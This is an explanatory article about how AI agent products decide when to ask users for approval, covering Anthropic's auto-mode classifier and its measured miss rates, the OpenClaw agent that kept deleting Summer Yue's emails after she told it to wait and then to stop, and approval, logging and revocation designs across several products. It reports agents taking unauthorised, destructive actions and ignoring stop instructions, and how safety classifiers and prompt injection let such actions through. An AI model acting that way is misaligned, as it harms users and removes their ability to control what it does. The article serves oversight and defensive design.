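If people approve almost everything an agent requests, software might review the requests better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's automatic approver. Actions unlikely to do harm, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. A classifier, which is also an AI model, judges the rest. It sees the user's messages and the action Claude has requested. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages Claude has read, which might contain an attacker's text. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude has to stop and ask the user.

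The classifier missed about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent does something its user never authorised while trying to help. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | about 8 | about 2 |
| 9,990 harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,950 |

Only about one block in six is justified, but the unjustified blocks cause limited disruption because Claude usually finds another way to do a harmless task. The two harmful actions that get through matter more, and their severity depends on whether they delete a scratch file or a customer database.

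The figure of 10 harmful actions is an assumption, and the 17% miss rate is uncertain. Anthropic tested the classifier on only 52 real overeager actions and it missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is more reliable because it comes from 10,000 real actions, though all of them came from Anthropic's own employees.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The instruction "clean up my inbox" is just as vague.

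Auto mode did much worse on a harder test, in which researchers placed things the agent was allowed to touch next to things it wasn't. It missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of those actions were of a type that never reaches the classifier, but auto mode still missed about 70% of the rest. The cases were designed to be hard, so the result is consistent with the 17% figure. It suggests that the classifier is least reliable when the user has been unclear, which is also when the agent is most likely to go wrong.

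All these rates come from a programming agent, and none measures prompt injection. An overeager agent doesn't try to disguise its actions, whereas an attacker can choose an action that looks like part of the task. In a test closer to data theft, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

Even so, auto mode did far better than the paid testers, who caught only six dangerous commands that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Evidence from real use is weaker but also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in who uses each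 one and for what.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. On 22 October 2026, it said that from the following week auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who aren't programmers will then depend on auto mode's check, but the published error rates for that check are for programming work.

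### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to do anything until she approved, but it began deleting emails anyway. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she sent it three messages telling it to stop, but it continued. She finally ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it there.

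Accounts differ on what Yue lost. Axios reported that the agent deleted files from her Mac, but her own posts, which Willison reproduces, describe it deleting emails from her inbox. The agent ran on her Mac, which may explain the confusion. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number of emails in the hundreds. Her screenshot shows the agent planning to move old mail to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of it, but she doesn't say in these posts whether she did.

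Yue wrote that her instruction to ask first had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that compaction happens in long sessions, when the model's context fills up and the software compresses it to make room. This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it fits what happened, and it explains why weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox would have been a poor guide to how the agent would behave on a large one.

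Yue's instruction to ask her first was only text in the model's context. With an approval step, the harness holds each deletion until the user agrees, whatever the context contains. Compaction could still have removed Yue's instruction, but a prompt would have appeared on her screen before the first deletion.

Yue's messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness, because they were also just text for the model to process. A dependable stop button shuts down the program, as Yue eventually did by hand. An access token that let the agent read email but not delete it would have been better still, since the agent's job was to suggest deletions.

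### What each product asks about

Developers have to decide which actions deserve a question, and they have reached different answers.

Muse asks its user before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email, but it can go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Users can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Meta executives told Axios they were trying not to ask about every small action because people would start approving requests by reflex.

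According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot, OpenAI's always-on agent, may do by itself, and a separate check runs before it acts. When its user is busy with something else, a dot looks for ways to help, using read-only tools. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. This is a best case for approval because he had one short document to check and knew what he was owed.

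Purchases require stricter approval. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This check confirms who approved the purchase, but not that they read the list. OpenAI eventually wants to let users delegate more of this process.

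Approval is looser for website logins. Once a user approves a saved login, the ChatGPT dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login without seeing what the dot will do with it, although OpenAI's other checks may still apply.

At work, the person asked to approve an AI agent's action often didn't decide when the agent should ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026) describe a default, introduced in June, under which ChatGPT reads from connected apps automatically but asks before actions that could have important effects elsewhere, reveal sensitive information or be hard to undo. Administrators can change this default. Staff can't choose "always allow" in these prompts, though people with personal accounts sometimes can.

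Companies can also build their own agents in ChatGPT and share them among staff. By default, these agents need approval for any action that writes to another service, but the agent's author can change this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. An employee could use a colleague's agent without knowing that its author had turned off the approval requirement.

Work, an agent from the French company Mistral, follows a simpler rule. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, it asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected tool. Users can easily predict when it will ask, but busy users will get many prompts and may stop reading them.

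Grok Bot, the agent named in reports of Shane Mac's leaked bank details, runs most actions without asking for approval. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* says an automatic reviewer picks out the actions that need approval, and users can add their own rules about when to ask. The reviewer counts only the user's own messages as requests, so an instruction in a stranger's email shouldn't count as permission. The approval card shows the proposed operation and its details, as the first condition requires.

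The differences are easiest to see when an agent wants to send an email:

| Agent | What happens | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | It asks the user | The user can withhold permission to send altogether |
| Dots | The user's rules and a separate check determine whether it asks | The user |
| ChatGPT, workplace default | It asks if the action counts as important, as sending an email may | The administrator |
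| Shared workplace agents in ChatGPT | They ask the user | The agent's author |
| Mistral's Work | It asks the user | Not stated |
| Grok Bot | An automatic reviewer decides whether to ask | The user can add a rule to always ask |

Most of these products focus their approval prompts on changes and let the agent read freely. This reduces the number of prompts but does little to prevent leaks that happen before there is an email to approve, such as leaks through a web search.

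Users are also less able to review requests in time when agents work overnight. According to xAI, a request for approval expires after about 10 minutes if Grok Bot starts a task without its user. Letting the request expire is safer than acting without an answer, but a user who wakes up to find nothing done may be tempted to choose "always allow".

### Activity records and revocation

Any approval system will miss some bad actions, so users also need to be able to find out what an agent did and cut off its access. Muse shows its user a complete record of what it has done and what it plans to do, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The plans are more valuable than the record of past actions because the user can still stop them. Administrators can view the activity of their company's shared agents in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent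 built to finish the job* describes a separate tool for overseeing conversations and actions in ChatGPT Work.

An activity record is most useful when the damage can be repaired. The owner of an inbox can use it to see which emails to restore, and a company can use it to see which passwords to replace and which customers to warn. It is much less useful for noticing a problem in the first place, partly because somebody has to read it, and a person who accepts approval prompts without looking is unlikely to study a log.

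Revocation means withdrawing an agent's access, usually by disconnecting the account or cancelling the access token. Suppose a manipulated agent emails a customer list to a fraudster at 2 a.m. and its owner disconnects the mailbox at 8 a.m. The agent can't send anything else from that mailbox, but the fraudster still has the list. If the agent had emailed the list to a supplier by mistake, the owner could ask the supplier to delete it.

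Disconnecting an account doesn't necessarily remove information the agent has already saved from it. OpenAI says ChatGPT's app permissions are separate from its memory and its rules on keeping data. It also warns that limits on what an app can do don't necessarily cover data ChatGPT has already synced. A user who disconnects Gmail should therefore also check the agent's memory. Users of Muse can tell it to forget particular things.

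A dot's open website session doesn't depend on a connector, so the user has to end it by clearing the dot's cookies or wait for it to expire. An owner who suspects manipulation should do all this before reading the records, because the agent can keep sending data while the owner investigates.
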